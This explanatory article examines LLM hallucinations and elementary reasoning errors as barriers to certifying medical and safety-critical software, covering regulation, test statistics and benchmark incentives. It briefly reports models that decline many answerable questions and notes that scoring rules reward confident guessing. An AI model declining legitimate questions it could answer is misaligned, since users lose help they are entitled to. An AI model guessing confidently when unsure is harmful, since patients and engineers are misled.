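# Hallucination and elementary reasoning errors in large language models as barriers to certification in medicine and software

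## What hallucination is and what certification asks for

Large language models are programs that generate text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Doctors use them to draft notes and look up treatments, and programmers use them to write code. The models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, and they have also failed simple questions that a child can answer. In both medicine and safety-critical software, a maker must show that a product is safe enough for its stated purpose, and certification is the formal finding that the maker has done so. Hallucinations and elementary reasoning errors make certification difficult because they occur irregularly, in well-written text, on inputs that nobody listed beforehand.

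### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set out, a formula known as the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random in proportion to them. If z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting known as the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

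P(i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

The program appends the token it has drawn to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer ends.

Suppose the text so far is "The patient is allergic to", and three candidates, "penicillin", "latex" and "aspirin", have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities come to about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the lead of "penicillin" grows to 87%. No step in this calculation looks up the patient's allergies. If the patient's record forms part of the text so far, it will usually push up the score of the right word, and training on mostly accurate writing has a similar effect on general knowledge, which is why models are so often right. But the score measures how well a token continues the text, and nothing afterwards compares the finished sentence with the world. (Why training leaves these errors in place is the subject of a statistical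 account that OpenAI researchers gave in 2025.)

Random drawing also means that the same question can get different answers. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation but not all. Hosted services process many users' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the scores; successive requests may also run on different processors. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the probabilities of the next token fluctuated around an average. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small fluctuation can change which one is chosen and all the text that follows. Most conventional medical software, by contrast, is deterministic, so an engineer can reproduce a failure with the same input and trace its cause.

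### Factuality errors and faithfulness errors

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent, grammatical output that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. This definition covers two kinds of error. A factuality error is a false statement about the world, while a faithfulness error is a departure from the document, recording or instruction that the user supplied. The vaccine example below, which concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), comes from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025). The other examples are invented.

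| | Factuality error | Faithfulness error |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | A chatbot gives 8 grams as the most paracetamol an adult may take in a day. The usual limit is 4 grams. | An article reports that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. The summary has the FDA rejecting it. |
| Programming | An assistant explains that Python's `list.sort()` returns a new, sorted list. In fact it reorders the existing list and returns `None`. | A function raises an error on negative numbers. The documentation that the model writes for it promises a result of zero. |

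The two faults can occur separately. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail that may well be true but is missing from the source text. In a medical note, a detail that nobody mentioned during the visit is an error even if it is correct, because readers treat the note as a record of the visit. Conversely, a faithful summary of a mistaken document repeats the mistake.

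The distinction also affects how reviewers check the output. A reviewer who has the source can check faithfulness by reading it, but checking facts may require an expert or a literature search. In retrieval, a system fetches passages from a chosen collection and the model answers from them. Much of its appeal is that it turns many questions of fact into questions of whether the answer matches the passage.

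Critics object to the word "hallucination" because in medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model perceives nothing. Some prefer "confabulation", the neurological term for producing false memories without intending to deceive, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted in its 2024 risk profile for generative AI. "Fabrication" is plainer, but it fits invented references better than it fits a summary that turns an approval into a rejection. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 for "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for truth. They objected to "hallucination" partly because it suggests a faulty perception that better data might correct, whereas in their view the program was never tracking the truth. One objection to Frankfurt's term is that it describes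 a speaker's attitude, so it likens the program to a person as much as "hallucination" does. "Hallucination" remains the usual term in the technical literature.

### Errors of reasoning

Some surveys use "hallucination" even more broadly. Alansari and Luqman count the answer 50 to 5 + 5 × 5 as a hallucination. The correct answer is 30, and 50 comes from adding before multiplying. This error is a wrong step from correct premises, not an invented fact or a misquoted source. It helps to separate such errors from hallucinations because different checks catch them.

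A single answer can contain both a hallucination and an elementary reasoning error. Say a parent asks how much paracetamol syrup to give a child who weighs 20 kilograms, when the syrup holds 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres. The model replies that the "2023 National Paediatric Dosing Charter" sets the dose at 15 milligrams per kilogram, so the child needs 300 milligrams, or 10 millilitres. No such charter exists, so the citation is a hallucination. The arithmetic is also wrong, since 300 milligrams of paracetamol is 12.5 millilitres of this syrup. Looking up the charter would expose the invented source but not the wrong volume, while redoing the calculation would correct only the volume. A maker who wants to certify a dosing assistant has to control both kinds of error, and can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

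### Intended use, risk class and the routes to market

Certifiers judge a product, not a language model in general, against its intended use, which is the maker's statement of what it is for, who will use it and on whom. The same model could be part of a tool that drafts appointment letters, which needs no medical clearance, and one that recommends drug doses, which does. The intended use determines the risk class, which largely determines the evidence required. General-purpose chatbots fit this scheme poorly because their makers state no medical purpose for them, and in 2026 the FDA proposed examining AI more like licensing bodies examine clinicians.

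In the United States, all medical devices must meet general controls, such as registration, truthful labelling and the reporting of injuries. Class I devices usually need little more. FDA (2021) places a device in class II when general controls alone cannot give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, but adding special controls, such as a required performance test, can. According to older FDA guidance, even special controls are not enough for class III devices. These generally need premarket approval, in which the agency evaluates clinical evidence that the maker submits for its own product before it is sold.

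Most AI devices take a lighter route, the 510(k), named after a section of the statute. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*, the maker must show that its device is "as safe and effective, that is, substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The statute, as quoted in Johner Institute's *predicate device substantial equivalence*, requires both devices to have the same intended use.

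A product that does something new may have no predicate. Under FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, its maker can instead show that general controls, with special controls where necessary, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the intended use. A successful De Novo request puts the device in class I or II without premarket approval, according to FDA's *medical device de novo classification process* (2021). Later makers can cite the device as a predicate. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices up to 2023, of which 668 came through the 510(k), 20 through De Novo and 3 through premarket approval.

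In the European Union, which has no single agency that clears medical devices, a maker puts the CE mark on its own product to declare that it meets EU law. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the maker first needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to audit makers' quality systems and technical files. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this certificate because the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts it in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

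### Acceptable risk

Medical device makers in the United States and Europe follow two international standards. One of them, ISO 14971, covers risk management. The maker lists the ways its product could cause harm, estimates how probable and how severe each harm is, and reduces any risk that exceeds the limits it set beforehand. It then judges whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and keeps collecting data after the product is on sale.

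An invented allergy in an automatically drafted note harms the patient only if a clinician signs the note and somebody later withholds a useful drug because of it. If one draft in 100 contained such an error and clinicians missed one in ten of them, one signed note in 1,000 would carry the error. The maker could lower that figure by improving the model or by making the review more effective. ISO 14971 accepts either measure if there is evidence that it works, so a review step that tired clinicians click through would count for very little.

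IEC 62304 covers building and maintaining medical software. It sorts software into classes A, B and C by the worst injury a failure could contribute to, and the maker must assume for this classification that the failure will happen. Class C, where death or serious injury is possible, requires the most documentation: written requirements, a detailed design, tests of each unit and of the whole, and control over every change. The standard also has a category for components that someone else built without these records, "software of unknown provenance", which fits a language model rented from an outside company. The maker of the medical software must write down what it needs such a component to do and identify the exact version in use. Aviation has a separate software standard that is stricter in places.

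The FDA's legal test is *reasonable* assurance for the intended use, and ISO 14971 refers throughout to acceptable risk, so neither the FDA nor a notified body demands a product that never errs. This somewhat weakens a mathematical argument that people often make against language models. Cossio recounts a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate. The proof pairs each successive stage of a model's training with a question, and defines the correct answer as something other than what the model would output at that stage. Every stage is then wrong about at least one question. The proof is sound, but it works for any computer program, including the software in a pacemaker, because it defines the "truth" solely to contradict the program. Cossio concludes that models should not make safety-critical decisions without outside safeguards or human control. That may be good advice,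 but the theorem doesn't give the error rate for a particular use, which a certifier needs.

### What clearance leaves unproved

Clearance through the 510(k) establishes that a device compares acceptably with an older one, but not that patients do better. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *PLOS Digital Health*, August 2026) is a census of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. The team searched FDA summaries, ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed for evidence on each device.

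Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or loss of function. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for benefit. Radiology, with 1,059 devices, accounted for three of the 34 trials.

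Three is probably an undercount, because Abulibdeh and colleagues did not search systematically for unregistered studies, could not see makers' internal data, and could not open every FDA summary. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the gap may not be specific to AI. Radiology makes up 78% of the list, so most of these products analyse images and do not write text. Even so, the count shows how much a clearance can rest on comparison alone. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of orthopaedic AI devices reported no clinical testing and relied on their resemblance to a predicate.

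### The rule of three

How much testing would show that a model's errors are rare enough? Suppose each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n tests in a row all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

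For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, all n tests would pass less than one time in twenty.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
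| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Drug regulators already rely on this arithmetic. When a side effect never appears in a trial, regulatory guidance has companies set the upper limit of its frequency at three divided by the number of patients, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. In software, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) tested language models on translating plain English into SysML v2, a formal notation for engineering designs. After rounds of automatic correction, all 604 cases passed the conformance checks. The paper concludes only that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for cases like those it tested.

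One failure in n tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a maker who sees one error in 3,000 tests can claim only a rate below about 1 in 630. Showing an improvement takes even more tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a developer who claims to have halved a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is 0.77 times as probable at the old rate as at the new one, so it is hardly evidence of improvement. By Kaur's formula, shifting the odds tenfold in favor of the claim would take about 4,600 prompts without a failure.

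Tests on this scale are practical when a computer can mark the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports evaluations of up to a million trials on school arithmetic problems, built from templates with fixed wording and changing numbers. On one template, three small models failed between 2.5 and 6.1 times in 10,000. Where a model never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate was about 5 in a million. Medical advice cannot be marked automatically in this way, so a clinician would have to judge each of 3,000 answers.

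### Open-ended input

The derivation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the demands the product will face in use. For a shutdown system in a power plant, engineers can describe the possible demands and estimate how often each occurs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calls this distribution of demands the operational profile and shows that a failure rate has no meaning without one. If P(x) is the probability that a user makes request x, the overall failure rate is the sum of P(x) over the requests on which the system fails. Two hospitals with the same software but different patients can therefore have different failure rates.

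Zhao gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resemble the easier test, the expected score is about 87%. If nine in ten resemble the harder one, it drops to about 59%, with no change to the model. People can type anything into a chat window, so the maker of a conversational product has to guess the proportions before release, and they may shift afterwards.

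Even a correct list of topics doesn't specify how each question will be worded. A calculator that ignores spaces gives the same result for "17+25" and "17 + 25", and an engineer can confirm this by reading the code. There is no such guarantee for language models. Zhao cites experiments on Llama 2, now an old model, in which format changes that preserved the meaning changed accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. The effect may be smaller in current models, but testing them is still difficult because an error-free result on one phrasing doesn't establish that the model will handle others correctly.

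Rewording also threatens the assumption that tests are independent. If 3,000 tests are made from 300 questions in ten versions each, and the versions of a question tend to pass or fail together, the test set carries little more information than 300 separate tests. The bound then rises from 1 in 1,000 towards 1 in 100. Imperfect marking also weakens the bound. If reviewers notice only half of all errors, 3,000 apparently clean answers are evidence only for a rate below 1 in 500. Reviewers may well miss errors, because hallucinations are fluent by definition.

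All of this is easier with a narrower product. If a tool accepts a few numbers and returns one of a dozen fixed recommendations, its maker can sample its operational profile, and its answers are easy to mark.

### Silent updates

Test results also apply only to the version of a system that was tested. Many products send their requests to a model on another company's servers, and that company can change the model, its filters, or the hidden instructions that accompany each request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines its title term as changes that materially affect behaviour and that the provider does not disclose. The paper examines nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering requests was the one in the safety report. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used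 one model name for ten documented releases in nineteen months.

Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected unannounced changes, or 0.86 per model per year. None occurred at OpenAI, and 34 of the 37 affected models whose weights are public. The rate is an estimate, because the method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software and the providers confirmed none of the specific changes. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that a better-known example, the fall in GPT-4's directly runnable code from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, compared openly different versions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites that fall as a change without a new version.

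For a certified product, any such change means that the 3,000 clean tests no longer apply to the system now in use. It also undermines the version records that IEC 62304 requires. Makers can protect themselves by running a fixed copy of the model on their own servers, or by paying for a dated version that the provider promises not to alter, though they then have to trust that promise. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that labels each deployment with a digital fingerprint of its contents, so checking is already technically possible. The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists future modifications with a test for each, so that the maker does not need a new submission for each update, but such a plan helps only with changes that the maker knows about.

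## OpenAI's 2025 account of why language models hallucinate

Whether a maker can remove hallucinations from a product depends on what causes them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to the statistics of learning from text and to tests that reward models for guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which added an experiment on four leading models.

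### From writing text to judging it

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a huge body of text, producing a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The paper's mathematics concerns base models, and its main idea is that writing valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid.

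Take all the plausible texts a model might write, and divide them into a valid set V and a set of errors E. Assume, generously, that the training text contains no errors. Now make up a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test: mark an item valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

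err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_IIV ("is it valid?") is the share of test items that it misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to texts above the cutoff.

The factor of 2 arises from both kinds of mistake the classifier can make. It misclassifies errors above the cutoff as valid. Each of these makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. The classifier also misclassifies valid texts below the cutoff as errors. If these texts account for 30% of the training distribution, they make up 15% of the test. A well-calibrated model must then also put about 30% of its own probability below the cutoff. Nearly all of that goes to errors, because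 each valid text below the cutoff gets at most 1/|E| and together they account for little of it.

A missing birthday illustrates the bound. Suppose one person's birthday is absent from the training text, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the classifier marks every date invalid. It errs only on the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_IIV is 1/2. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

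Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the texts above the cutoff too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would usually make that correction. But δ measures calibration only against the training text, so a model that declined to answer far more often than that text does would count as miscalibrated even if its confidence matched its accuracy. The bound therefore does not rule out avoiding hallucinations through post-training, and Kalai and colleagues state in a heading that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models".

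### Facts that appear once

Grammar and spelling follow patterns, so a model that has seen enough text rarely gets them wrong. A birthday follows no pattern. For arbitrary facts of this kind the paper gives a second bound, which depends on the singleton rate sr, the share of training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training text. With N training examples, and at least m possible wrong answers to every question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

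err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a net belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text likewise indicates how many facts it lacks. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms matter less as the training text grows. With 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates per person, they lower the bound from 20% to about 18%.

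Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version without questions or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large relative to the number of possible unseen statements, and that fixing this requires a further assumption about how probable each statement is. These results concern idealised facts that follow no pattern. The closest medical example to a birthday is a rare side effect that appears in a single case report, but much of medicine does follow patterns, and a model can sometimes infer a fact it has never seen.

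The singleton rate also doesn't account for some hallucinations. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, even though the titles of published papers tend to appear many times, on authors' home pages and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. These errors are consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. But a maker could not estimate a product's actual error rate by counting rare facts in the training text, even if the model's supplier disclosed that text.

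### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, and the second half of the paper explains why this has happened less than one might expect. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess at a birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. However unsure the model is, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

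Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but may still score "I don't know" below a helpful answer that contains factual errors. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, gives a model zero whether it submits a broken fix or says it could not find one. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes multiple-choice tests, where guessing raises the expected score even for a model with no relevant knowledge, from open questions, where guessing does so only if the model has some chance of producing the right answer.

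SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2024, shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. It has 4,326 short-answer factual questions, and a second language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on it, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

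| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini ranks ahead of GPT-5-mini by accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. In the last row, one added instruction raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 21% to 77%, so its low error rate on the plain questions came more from declining to answer than from knowing more. A certifier would therefore need to treat the wording of the instructions as part of the product under test.

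### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), then a model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, so guessing pays only above 75% confidence. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, and the *Nature* version has 3.)

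| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalties for wrong answers are old, and several national exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add a stated penalty, which they call an open rubric, and a proposal to build it into the main benchmarks rather than into separate hallucination tests that few developers pay attention to.

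The researchers tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system declined to answer. Gemini's errors fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%. But accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

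In the same runs, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, with penalties of 3 and 9 stated in the question. Declining every question would have scored higher. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

Abstaining has drawbacks too. *Know2Guess* (2026) tested whether models decline the right questions and answer the rest. Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of all questions. A clinical reference tool that declined this often would make few errors, but doctors would probably stop using it.

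Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer depends on the application and its users, which makes such a penalty impractical for a general benchmark. Setting one is easier for a device with a stated intended use, because ISO 14971 already requires its maker to estimate how bad each error would be. The resulting confidence threshold, t, may have to be very high. A perfectly calibrated model that answers whenever its confidence exceeds 90% could still be wrong in almost one answer in ten. To keep every answer's risk of error below 1 in 1,000, t would have to be 0.999 and the penalty 999 points. The maker would also have to show that such confidence is justified, which by the rule of three takes about 3,000 error-free tests on answers given at that confidence.

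### The theorem that every model must hallucinate

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a conclusion that seems to rule out any such remedy. Its proof, which Cossio recounts, defines the correct answers so that they contradict the model. A function f gives one correct output for every possible input, and the paper shows that every computable model fails on infinitely many inputs for some choice of f. More data or a larger network doesn't change this result. Asking the model to check itself doesn't either, because a model together with its self-check is just another computable model.

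Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A system that answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's post about the paper, makes the broader claim that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Xu and colleagues had already allowed for this. They write that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but that one which answers any question outside its training data will be wrong under some f. They also accept that the theorem does not apply to a system that draws on an outside database, because the database gives it another source of information about f.

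The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because f need not resemble the answers that a product's maker cares about. For example, a dosing aid that accepts whole-number weights from 1 to 150 kilograms and three strengths of syrup would have 450 possible inputs. A table could hold all the correct outputs, a language model could reproduce them, and a tester could check every one. The theorem does not rule out such a product being right every time.

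Because of the theorem, no maker could truthfully certify that a general problem solver answers every computable question correctly, or that self-checking removes all its errors. Xu and colleagues also give a concrete example of failure. Listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, so a model whose time budget grows more slowly must fail once n is large enough. A maker can exclude such tasks from the intended use.

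A chatbot limited to, say, questions about diabetes lies between these extremes. The theorem gives no error rate for it. The reply about abstention does not establish one either, because the system has to recognise which questions fall outside its domain and which answers are doubtful. If a language model does this, that step has its own error rate, which the maker has to measure.

### Measuring hallucination

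SimpleQA is still widely used because its answers are short and easy to grade. In 2025, Google DeepMind released SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions. Both tests record whether a model declined to answer, but headlines often give only the accuracy score.

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, builds a penalty into its main score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and software engineering. A software agent wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered them to be hard for leading models. One example, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than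 a wrong answer. If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, then

net score = 100 · (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes the questions the model got right. At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 on its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

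A model that holds few facts can also reach a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong. In one 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can hold few of the facts tested. OpenAI notes that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model. For example, a model that can't read Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that can read a little has to work out whether that is enough to answer.

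Neither test covers faithfulness. To measure it, a tester asks the model to summarize a document and checks whether the document supports each statement in the summary. The software company Vectara runs a well-known leaderboard that uses an automatic classifier for this check. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a blog post that compiles results from both leaderboards, gives hallucination rates on Vectara's test of 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. On AA-Omniscience, Opus 4.7 did better, with a net score of 26 against 20 for GPT-5.5. Summary tests are therefore the better place to start for a maker of a note-taking tool, although the classifier also makes mistakes.

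All these tests need a known answer or a source document. Semantic entropy needs neither, so a product could use it on live questions. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford described the method in *Nature* in 2024. The system asks the model the same question several times, and a language model groups the replies by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. If q_k is the share of replies in group k, the semantic entropy is

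H = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k

If a model is asked five times where the European Medicines Agency has its headquarters, it might reply "Amsterdam", "It is in Amsterdam", "Amsterdam, the Netherlands", "Amsterdam" and "London". The first four replies mean the same thing, so the two meanings have shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy H is about 0.50. A measure that compared only the wording would have counted four different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Three different answers give H = ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible value for three replies. A product could decline to answer when H is above some cutoff.

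Semantic entropy detects answers that vary, which are not always the wrong ones. The European Medicines Agency moved from London in 2019, but a model trained mostly on older text might give "London" as its location five times out of five, with an entropy of zero. A certifier could count semantic entropy as a risk control whose detection rate the maker measures, but a low value does not prove that an answer is true.

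### Reasoning training and factual errors

Early figures suggested that reasoning models do not reliably catch their own false statements, even though they write out intermediate steps before answering. In April 2025 OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* compared two new reasoning models with their predecessor o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts. Willison (2025), a programmer, republished the results on his blog.

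| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

If both percentages refer to all questions, which the card does not make clear, the remainder is the abstention rate, and o3 attempted many more questions than o1, getting more right and more wrong. The smaller o4-mini did worse on both counts. Willison found the rise interesting but doubted that it deserved the headlines it got, partly because OpenAI had published so little about the test. The comparison also cannot be used to show that reasoning as such causes hallucination, because o1, o3 and o4-mini are all reasoning models.

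The scoring used in training offers a more specific explanation. Developers often train models to reason using problems whose final answers a computer can check. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a wrong answer and an honest refusal both score zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* links training on such rewards to hallucinations in models' use of software tools. Reasoning steps help when a model can work out the answer. For example, Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reliably counted letters that the same company's V3 miscounted. But reasoning cannot supply a fact that was missing from the training text, such as a person's birthday.

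Direct comparisons of models with and without reasoning have given conflicting results. OpenAI said in September 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning". CodingFleet claims that reasoning modes make hallucination two to three times as common, but its claim comes from a secondary compilation, which is weaker evidence than a controlled test. The effect of reasoning may well differ between recalling facts and summarising documents.

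The newest models make far fewer factual errors. The error rates in the table below are accuracy minus net score, except for GPT-5's, which is derived from its hallucination rate. The 2025 figures are from Jackson and colleagues. Those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are from Artificial Analysis and its later leaderboard, and the last row is from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Model | Leaderboard | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Net score |
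|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The gain is probably larger than it looks, since version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. It seems to come mainly from greater knowledge. When Claude 4.1 Opus lacked the correct answer, it gave a wrong one about 49% of the time, compared with about 57% for Fable 5.2 on a harder set of questions. Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon much lower hallucination rates of 4% each, so they were wrong on fewer than 4% of all questions, whatever their accuracy.

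The ranking of these models depends on the penalty for an error. Fable 5.2 leads when each error loses one point. With a three-point penalty, its score would drop from 67 to about 43, and a Gemini model with a hallucination rate of 4% would overtake it even if that model's accuracy were only 50%. With a nine-point penalty, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, worse than a system that declined every question, unless stating the penalty led it to decline more questions.

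None of these rates applies directly to a medical or programming product, because the questions are deliberately hard and the models answer them from memory. A product can search a chosen collection of documents, which supplies many missing facts. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, training that rewarded guessing still encourages a model to guess when the search finds nothing.

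## The Alice question and later tests of elementary reasoning

Elementary reasoning errors are harder to excuse than a wrong birthday, which a model usually gives because it lacks a fact. A reasoning question contains all the information needed to answer it. In 2024, most leading models failed a puzzle about a girl called Alice that many children can solve. Models have improved greatly since then, and the tests that exposed the early failures have drawn objections.

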